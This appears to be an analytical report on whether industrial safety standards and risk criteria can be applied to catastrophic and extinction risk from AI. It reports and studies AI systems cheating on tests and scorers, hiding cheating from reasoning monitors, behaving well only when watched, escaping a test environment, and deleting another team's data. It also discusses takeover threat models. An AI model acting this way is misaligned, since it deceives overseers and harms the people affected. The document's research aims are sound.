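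A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

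Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the arithmetic may be wrong. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the product of the chances that each part is. In an invented example, if an AI safety argument's theory had a 99 percent chance of being sound, its model 90 percent and its arithmetic 99.9 percent, the argument would have about an 11 percent chance of being flawed. The 90 percent figure would be generous for a model that has never had a real test.

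The same reasoning applies to aircraft. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, is the source for the third row of the table and considers a new system with a claimed failure rate of 1 in a billion per use. If an assessor is 99 percent sure of the claim, and sure that the rate is otherwise no worse than 1 in 1,000, the assessor can conclude only that the next use carries a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000. Safe operation then lowers this bound. An assessor who begins 80 percent sure of a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the worst-case risk down to 1 in 10,000. A small fleet of airliners can make 1,000 flights in a few weeks, but assessors cannot collect trials for AI catastrophe that quickly.

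A second argument reduces the doubt if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100. AI developers would have to show that their arguments are independent. For example, one argument might rest on tests of a model's behaviour and the other on reading its written reasoning. Both could fail if the model detects that it is being tested and its written reasoning does not mention this.

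The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case, so using the formula still requires the personal judgments they distrust. The formula cannot produce a trustworthy estimate of AI risk, but it does limit how low a figure a developer can credibly claim, even if one accepts the more reassuring forecasts.

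Suppose a developer argues that its models meet the drinking-water level for extinction, about 1 in 7 million a year. Suppose also that if the argument fails, the best remaining guess is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. The risk would then meet the drinking-water level only if the chance that the argument is flawed were below about 1 in 340. With the AI experts' 3 percent, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 2,700, a lower error rate than the adjusted retraction figures imply for published medical research.

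## Whether an AI catastrophe allows no second attempt

A flawed safety argument does less damage if people survive the mistake and can correct it, as aircraft makers did after the Comet and 737 MAX crashes. Many writers on AI risk believe that the worst AI catastrophe would be a one-shot event, one that leaves no chance to learn and try again. If they are right, regulators will never have an accident record for it. But people use "one-shot" for several claims, and most AI disasters fit only some of them.

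### Three claims in one phrase

In its simplest sense, the claim that an AI catastrophe allows no second attempt means that the harm is irreversible. Every death is irreversible, so "irreversible" here must mean that society as a whole could not recover and do better next time. Some people instead mean that the catastrophe is unprecedented, so nobody has seen how it unfolds. Others mean that it is untestable, because trials under safe conditions do not show what happens under dangerous ones.

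An event can have one of these properties without the others. The 1986 Chernobyl accident was unprecedented, but the nuclear industry learned from it. Engineers can't fully reproduce a space probe's journey on the ground or bring the probe back for repair, but they can build another if they lose it.

| AI scenario | Irreversible for society? | Unprecedented? | Untestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that kills dozens or thousands | No | Only in its death toll | Mostly not, since testers can attack copies of real networks |
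| Deliberate epidemic that kills thousands or millions | No | Partly, since natural epidemics are common | Partly, since nobody can release a virus as a test |
| AI agents that escape control until people stop them | No | No, small cases have occurred | Partly |
| Permanent loss of human control over AI | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

People can learn from a cyberattack or an epidemic that kills thousands and prepare better for the next one. Even after COVID-19, which killed millions, researchers and health agencies could study what had gone wrong. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp drop.

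Permanent loss of control means that AI systems have become so powerful that people can no longer correct them or switch them off, whether or not anyone dies. It is irreversible by definition, but its likelihood is a separate question. The chance of losing control, and of that loss becoming permanent, depends largely on whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems to control stronger ones.

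### The argument for a single attempt

The best-known case that an AI catastrophe allows no second attempt is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

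Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed." Developers can safely observe failures only in the first period, but the methods they develop then have to work in the second. A powerful AI would have a real option to kill everyone, which its weaker predecessors lacked, and if it did so, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

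The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but his neighbours could still overpower him and refuse him the real job. Even if he behaved well there, you would learn little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it has a real chance to seize power. But to know whether it would react the same way to a real chance, they would need a theory of how it thinks, and they could not test that theory safely either.

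The argument does not require a sudden jump in AI ability. Yudkowsky holds that even if AI becomes more powerful in small steps, lessons from the period when failures are survivable still have to carry over to the period when they are fatal. He makes this point in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's response to the book.

The argument also does not require exactly one attempt. Developers would keep releasing models after the first one that could take over, and a commenter in the same discussion compares this to a repeated game that people can lose only once. The number of attempts matters less than whether success with one model makes the next one safer. If each model capable of taking over had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the total risk would reach 50 percent after 69 models. If developers learned enough from each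 success to halve the chance for the next model, the total would never exceed 2 percent.

Another commenter objects that a change of conditions does not always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tested it there. This is a fair objection to the division into Before and After, which shows that developers' methods must work in new conditions but not that they will probably fail there. To argue that failure is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares add that designers of space probes sometimes succeed at the first attempt because they have well-tested physical theories, while AI developers have nothing comparable.

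A review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, concludes that the book does not prove its central thesis. The questions it considers open include what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who expect gradual progress think that a great deal will happen before then and that developers will learn from it.

### The case for learning along the way

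In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. Organisations also become cautious after failures like that of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

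Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to an AI that misunderstands its goal. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory, because organisations trust a system with major roles only after it has behaved well in minor ones.

An AI might pass those early tests by deceiving people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception important but call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that defenders can detect it by examining an AI's internal workings and by using other AI systems. They also want safeguards outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and human approval of important decisions, to limit the damage if detection failed. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises preparations for catastrophic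 risk as "We have work to do but we're on track."

An incident in July 2026 complicates this reasoning. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The attack caused trouble for an outside company before any organisation had trusted these agents with important work, so slow adoption does not protect against accidents during development. But people noticed the attack, stopped it and could investigate it, as gradualists would expect.

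Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the doubt. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects setting speculative risks aside. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some predictions in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed.

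The asteroid comparison also assumes the point in dispute. Astronomers could measure YR4's path from a safe distance, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, researchers can make the decisive observation of an AI only once it is able to take over.

Barak's version of gradualism is harder to answer, because he accepts that AI will eventually be able to cause human extinction and doesn't assume that developers will succeed in preventing it. He replaces the single Bob with a long series, in which early Bobs do short programming tasks and later ones do the work of interns, managers and perhaps mayors. For the book's scenario to happen, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at its other work. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that get larger over time. If humanity fails, he writes, it will have "had many shots and missed them all."

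The number of warnings would depend on how much deadlier each failure was than the last. Suppose an AI accident kills 50 people. Eight more disasters would come before one that killed everyone if each were ten times as deadly as the one before, but only two if each were a thousand times as deadly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expects fairly continuous progress, but thinks it will be so fast that developers won't get to catch and study several failed takeovers before one succeeds.

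### How a takeover could come without warning

A calculation from the discussion of Barak's post shows how steady progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by 1 percentage point a day, and it will act once the estimate reaches 23 percent. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by 5 points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent. The developers would probably stop it and could then study what had happened. But they do not know the threshold, or whether the AI makes its decisions this way.

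Barak replies that such an AI would have to care about almost nothing except taking over, and that some of its many copies, or similar models from other companies, would probably act too early and reveal the problem. Another commenter answers that AI systems might wait for more capable successors if they expected those successors to share their goals. Researchers could then study only the systems that were too clumsy to hide, and these might differ from the more skilful ones in the ways that matter.

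The dispute is therefore about whether dangerous tendencies would appear early. Both sides can cite current systems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved both exceeding their instructions and some form of deception. Gradualists can cite these cases as evidence that current AI systems do try to conceal things and get caught. But the list can include only attempts that somebody discovered, so it can't be used to estimate how many attempts at concealment succeeded.

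### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 article by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains their distinction between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, becomes apparent in normal operation. A hidden failure does not, so a spare tyre can go flat without anyone noticing until the driver needs it.

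Hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, because people seldom use it. A valve that should cut off fuel to a faulty furnace may have been stuck open for years. When the furnace malfunctions, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown. Operators can usually fix an evident failure if they survive it.

Industry finds many hidden failures by deliberately testing the equipment. AI developers do something similar with "honeypots", simulated situations in which a model has an incentive to deceive its trainers or break out of its environment. If the model tries to do either, the developers have a warning. The MIRI article objects to training the model until it passes, which some developers might do next. That training could make the model honest, or it could turn an evident failure into a hidden one by making the model better at recognising honeypots and deceiving the people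 who run them.

Google accidentally ran a small version of this experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which this error caused a penalty for taking shortcuts to apply to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

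| Cheating, counted from 100 cases at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | About 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | About 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | About 46 |

The case counts in the table are based on the assumption that cheating rose as much as the signs of it did. On that assumption, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen apparent cheating fall by more than half, while actual cheating rose by a quarter.

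Google's run was small and was not part of any model it released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the cause is fairly clear, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise its models' written reasoning. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about deceptive AI expects a similar pattern more broadly: as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour will fall to zero by default, "and it will seem like progress."

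Training in this run penalised silent cheating less than open cheating, so it favoured silence even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone. Developers can avoid this particular cause by not penalising the model's reasoning. They would have more trouble with a model that deliberately concealed its failures.

### Failures that depend on who is watching

Engineering statistics assume that a part behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A worn valve sticks at a rate that depends on its age, temperature and maintenance. Some parts fail only under conditions that never occur in normal use, but engineers can create those conditions in tests. Aircraft makers bend a test wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and the wing cannot deliberately withstand the test and then break later.

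A capable AI might do the equivalent by behaving well whenever it expected people to catch it and misbehaving once they could no longer stop it. Its failure rate in tests would then be almost useless for predicting its failure rate when failure mattered most. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes this strategy possible but doesn't prove that any current model has it.

A commenter on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that a model that never cheats in tests could be reliably honest, or could cheat only when it benefits from doing so. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose a regulator gives an 80 percent chance that a new model is careless and cheats in 1 percent of tests, a 19 percent chance that it never cheats anywhere, and a 1 percent chance that it is strategic and cheats only outside tests. The model then passes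 1,000 tests without cheating. A careless model would do this only about once in 23,000 times, so the regulator can almost rule out carelessness. But the other two types were certain to pass, so the chance that the model is strategic rises from 1 percent to 5 percent.

Better tests would change this result. If a strategic model mistook one test in 100 for a real opportunity and cheated on it, it too would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000. This is the strongest part of Barak's case, because a deceptive AI would have to avoid every such mistake. But the calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. Copies of one model share the same judgement, so a thousand similar tests might all fail to fool it for the same reason. And a test that offers money or a better score may not reveal what the model would do with a real chance of escaping human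 control.

Strategic behaviour therefore makes test statistics less useful, but not worthless. Banks and police forces vary their checks and keep some secret, which helps them catch some of the people who conceal their intentions, but these institutions also survive the cases they miss.

### What small failures can predict

A precursor is a smaller failure that shares causes with a larger accident and can warn of it. For each serious fault at a reactor, US nuclear regulators estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They can make this estimate because they know which other safeguards were working and what each would have done. A fault counts as a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million.

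AI testers have good data on small failures but no such model of what might follow. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company files the results under "loss of control". In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

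| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The averages can also hide important differences. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario, but the first model's developer would know where to look for the fault.

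The results support gradualists in one respect. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, so developers can apparently reduce a known fault from one version to the next. The table cannot show how much of any reduction comes from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks, some with instructions not to cheat and some without. Without such instructions, 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved cheating. An earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in 3.4 percent of successes, and another in only 0.3 percent of all logs. The audits covered different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they differ by as much as a hundredfold, which is reason not to treat any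 one of them as the true rate. When the researchers told models not to cheat and added increasingly severe warnings, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems.

The runs are also not always independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. If the correlation in cheating between agents in a network were 0.2, results from 256 agents would carry about as much information as results from five independent ones. Testing agents alone could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in groups.

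Cheating on small tasks is a precursor of catastrophe only if the two share causes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the claim that they do in a headline. Vaid gives this claim some support. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

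But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. The models learned by trial and error, and nobody told them the cheats existed. The training tasks were probably less realistic than Anthropic's own, so the result doesn't cancel the earlier evidence. It does suggest that the link between petty cheating and serious misbehaviour depends on how developers train a model, so one conversion rate would not work for all models.

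Even if tampering with a scorer and attempting a takeover had the same cause, that would not give a probability of catastrophe. Both ignore what people want, but a takeover also requires much greater ability and the failure of many safeguards. AISI did not ask any model to cheat in its hacking evaluations, but every frontier model it tested tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. If the rate fell tenfold while the average harm per case rose a thousandfold, the expected harm would still rise a hundredfold.

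Records from ordinary use at least show how severe each failure was. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of them negligible, 38.1 percent minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a harmless annoyance, so mandatory incident reports would be a better source.

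Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because asteroids of every size obey the same physics. The falling series from severe incidents to deaths can't be extended to AI catastrophe in the same way, because an AI might not attempt a takeover until it was capable enough to succeed. The "severe" category covers irreversible or critical harm such as lost data, and a company could lose thousands of databases without coming any closer to a loss of control. It could also lose none because its model had stopped making careless mistakes, but the chance of a deliberate takeover would still be unmeasured.

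## Separate harms to particular people and one harm to everyone

Of the groups covered by the aviation, radiation and drinking-water risk levels, only radiation workers are clearly particular people, each with a name and a dose record. People often assume that these levels protect particular people in general, whereas a large AI catastrophe could kill anyone or everyone.

### Whom the limits protect

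A nuclear plant's neighbours have no personal dose records, so regulators apply the public limit to a "representative person", an imagined individual whose dose is typical of the most exposed group.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates hazards from work, calls its version a "hypothetical person". For a nuclear site, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and someone who stands at the worst spot throughout an accidental release. Perhaps nobody lives like this, but a plant that is safe for these three should be safe for its real neighbours. The method also stops employers from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every few months, which they could do if regulators looked only at real individuals.

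Engineers certify an aircraft without using passengers' names, and although the airline knows those names, nobody knows in advance which passengers will die. Drinking water reaches nearly everyone, and WHO calculates its guideline values for a hypothetical adult of standard weight who drinks a standard amount. The risk levels in these sectors therefore mostly protect whoever happens to be in a certain position, such as that of a passenger.

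Contaminated drinking water, like AI, could put everyone at risk. If everyone's water contained one carcinogen at the WHO level, up to about 1,100 of the world's 8 billion people would develop cancer each year as a result. Most of them would be strangers who fell ill at different times, and the rest of the world would carry on. The worst AI catastrophes would instead threaten the same 8 billion people with correlated harm, which strikes many people together or not at all.

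Even the risks that drinking water poses to different people are slightly correlated. If toxicologists have overestimated how dangerous a chemical is, there will be fewer cancers than predicted everywhere people drink it. But the total would still be between zero and a few thousand a year.

### The same average with very different disasters

Individual risk is the probability that one particular person is harmed in a given period. For deaths among the public, one in a million a year is the closest figure to a common standard. HSE treats it as the point below which a risk is broadly acceptable, and the Danish EPA (2009) found that European countries had converged on roughly the same figure. According to TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards*, constant exposure to this risk would shorten an average life by about a day.

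If each of 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year. When the deaths are independent, the actual number is between about 7,800 and 8,200 in most years. But each person's risk is also one in a million if there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year, although in almost every year nobody dies.

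| Pattern of harm | Deaths in one event | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deaths | 1 | 8,000 a year |
| Airliner crashes | 200 | 40 a year |
| Disasters that kill one person in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 1 in a million years |

Every row gives the same expected deaths and, if chance picks the victims, the same individual risk. A regulator who looks only at individual risk therefore cannot tell these hazards apart. Over a century, the hazard in the first row would kill about 800,000 people, while the hazard in the last row would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. HSE's upper limit for risks imposed on the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times higher than the individual risk in these rows. If that limit were applied to extinction, which HSE never intended, it would allow a chance of about 1 percent per century.

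Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show how this works for two people. If their risks of death are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the probability that both die is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one of their examples, the first person has a 50 percent chance of dying and the second has a 25 percent chance. The chance that both die is 12.5 percent if the risks are independent, 25 percent if the second person dies only when the first does, and zero if they never die together. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in all three cases.

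In a large population, even a tiny correlation matters. If *N* people face equal risks and the correlation between any two people's deaths is *ρ*, the variance in the number of deaths is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the deaths were independent. With 8 billion people, a correlation of one in a billion would multiply the variance by nine and make the usual range of yearly deaths three times as wide.

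Correlated harm is a matter of degree, and it also occurs in the older sectors. Everyone on an airliner may die in the same crash, and a reactor accident can expose a whole region. Millions of people who consult one AI model could suffer from the same fault in it. The most severe AI harms differ because a single event could reach everyone.

### Limits on large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants faced a smaller version of this problem decades ago, because one explosion can destroy a neighbourhood. Several countries added limits on societal risk, which is the probability that a single event harms at least a given number of people. Regulators usually draw these limits on a graph that plots *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, against *N*.

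The limit on such a graph is a line of the form *F* = *C*/*N*^*α*. *C* is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and *α* sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If *α* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If *α* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, so the regulator gives extra weight to large accidents.

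HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at one industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived close to oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed studies of the risk there, and ministers judged it only just tolerable after improvements. HSE turned that judgment into a general criterion, but warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

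The British criterion is also weaker in practice than it sounds. When HSE made estimates for all of the UK's major-hazard sites, about 1,400 in total, around 50 exceeded it. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions about whether a safety measure is worth its cost should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go." But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing improvements where the only concern is societal risk.

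The Dutch criterion for industrial sites limits the yearly probability of an accident to 0.001 divided by the square of the number killed. Officials devised it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to other hazardous sites. For 50 deaths it allows 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. But *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis, points out that Dutch officials give large death tolls no extra weight when they assess flood defences.

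California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk also starts at about fifty deaths, and at that size the British criterion gives a usable comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance to an AI event of roughly that size by 2050, which works out at about 4 percent a year, or 200 times the British figure. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers the whole industry and includes events that do only financial damage, but a regulator could reduce both mismatches.

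### Extending the criteria to everyone

HSE's figure covers only one size of accident, so extending it requires a value for *α*. The table uses 1, the more lenient choice.

| Deaths in one event | British criterion, extended | Dutch criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 million | 1 in 800 million | 1.6 in 10¹⁷ |
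| 8 billion | About 1 in a trillion | About 2 in 10²³ |

Regulators already disagree widely about the accidents in the second row. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year, which British authorities used for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, which Swiss authorities used for fixed installations and tunnels. In the last row, the two extended criteria differ by a factor of 80 billion, so the answer depends almost entirely on *α*, which nobody chose with extinction in mind.

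Even the lenient figure would be useless to a regulator. No developer could support a claim of 1 in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far greater. Freitas-Groff's average for known extinction threats, including natural hazards such as asteroids, is roughly 1 in a million a year, nearly a million times higher. A regulator who enforced the extended criterion would have to refuse every project with any conceivable route to extinction, so careful and careless developers would both fail and learn nothing from the result.

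These criteria also have little theory to guide their extension. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) consider this the criteria's main weakness in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, and ask how such standards can be a sound basis for decisions. Ministers deciding what was tolerable at Canvey Island could at least consider a real place, its jobs and its neighbours, but a limit for 8 billion deaths has no comparable judgment behind it.

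### Whether people mind one large accident more

Some regulators have justified a steeper line by saying the public wants it. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people appeared to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Most experimental results suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between policies affecting other people's lives. Thirteen showed a preference for the option that risked many deaths at once, three showed the reverse, and three were mixed.

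In one study, 222 people were asked whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20 percent thought so, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, notes that many agencies give extra weight to large accidents without evidence that lay people want it. Some of his participants said that officials should answer for repeated small accidents, but that a rare large one was bad luck.

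The wording of the question has a large effect on people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72 percent of participants chose the certain option. When they described the same results as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

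The kind of hazard may matter too. A study that asked about nuclear accidents found strong aversion to a catastrophe, while Rheinberger's study of road accidents found none. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly averse to large accidents, although they may have been thinking of their own responsibilities.

A loss shared with others may even seem smaller. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, cite research in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the risk was described as affecting their whole community. The participants might have expected the government to help, which would be a sensible reason to buy less insurance but not to care less about extinction.

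These experiments don't settle how regulators should treat an AI catastrophe, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People also become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows, so their answers about millions of deaths may reflect difficulty imagining the number more than a considered view. But the experiments do undermine the claim that a steep line simply reflects what the public wants, so a regulator who wants one needs an ethical argument for it.

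### Why deaths together might be worse

*Catastrophic Risk*, by the philosopher Stefánsson, begins with a train fire at Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The country mourned for two days. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, and nobody called those deaths a catastrophe. If every death matters equally, it is hard to see why the train fire deserved a stronger response.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, analysts give no extra weight to deaths that happen simultaneously, because they multiply the expected number of deaths by a fixed value for each. There is a democratic argument for this approach. In the example with 8 billion people, everyone has the same chance of dying whether the deaths are separate or simultaneous. If people care only about their own survival, nobody has a reason to prefer one arrangement, and a regulator who does prefer one is overruling everyone.

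But besides surviving themselves, people want their children, friends and country to outlast them, and separate deaths leave nearly all of that intact. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. Both have the same expected toll, but he would address the one-in-a-million risk first, because losing two-thirds of all Americans would do more than a million times the damage of losing 200. Hospitals, farms and governments can replace 200 people, but they could not function after losing most of their staff.

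A person who maximises expected value can accept this argument without a special rule for catastrophes, by counting the collapse as part of the harm. Stefánsson points out that one popular definition of catastrophic risk, which compares risks with the same expected number of deaths, also requires known probabilities. It therefore cannot classify risks whose probabilities are unknown, and he gives the risks from AI as an example.

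### Equal risks and shared fates

Avoiding catastrophes can conflict with treating people fairly. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proved that anyone who prefers to spread independent risks evenly must accept a greater chance of many deaths together. Suppose a hazard will kill an average of one person in a group of 100. If one person bears the entire risk, exactly one person dies. If each of the 100 bears an independent 1 percent risk, the risk is shared more fairly, but there is a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths.

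Hammerton and colleagues (1982) put this choice to 118 people, and 100 preferred the certain death of one unidentified person. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 participants chose the equal risks. The two groups may have understood the question differently, since a certain death can seem fair as long as nobody knows whose it will be.

Keeney's proof depends on the risks being independent. Bernard and colleagues show that without this assumption, a regulator can sometimes both equalise risks and make it less likely that people die together. In one of their examples, two people each have a 3 in 8 chance of dying but never die together. The US president and vice president avoid travelling on the same aircraft for a similar reason, since their risks are about equal and one crash cannot kill both.

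Keeney's conflict largely disappears for extinction. Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so lowering it doesn't make the distribution of risk less fair. But a preference for equal outcomes can lead to the strange conclusion that people should risk dying together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. If they fly separately, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four will die. Schelling thought they should fly together, because if they died, hardly anyone would be left to grieve.

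Extinction would also leave no one to grieve, but few people would consider that a benefit. Schelling's argument works for the family because the rest of the world goes on and the family can make the choice for itself. Neither is true when a developer takes a risk of extinction on behalf of humanity.

### Small risks to very many people

People will spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent one expected death among thousands of miners. Philosophers disagree about whether they should. Defenders of the extra spending point out that the trapped miner will almost certainly die without help, while each of the others faces only a tiny risk. Critics reply that safer mines also save real people, and that it is arbitrary to value them less because nobody will know who they are.

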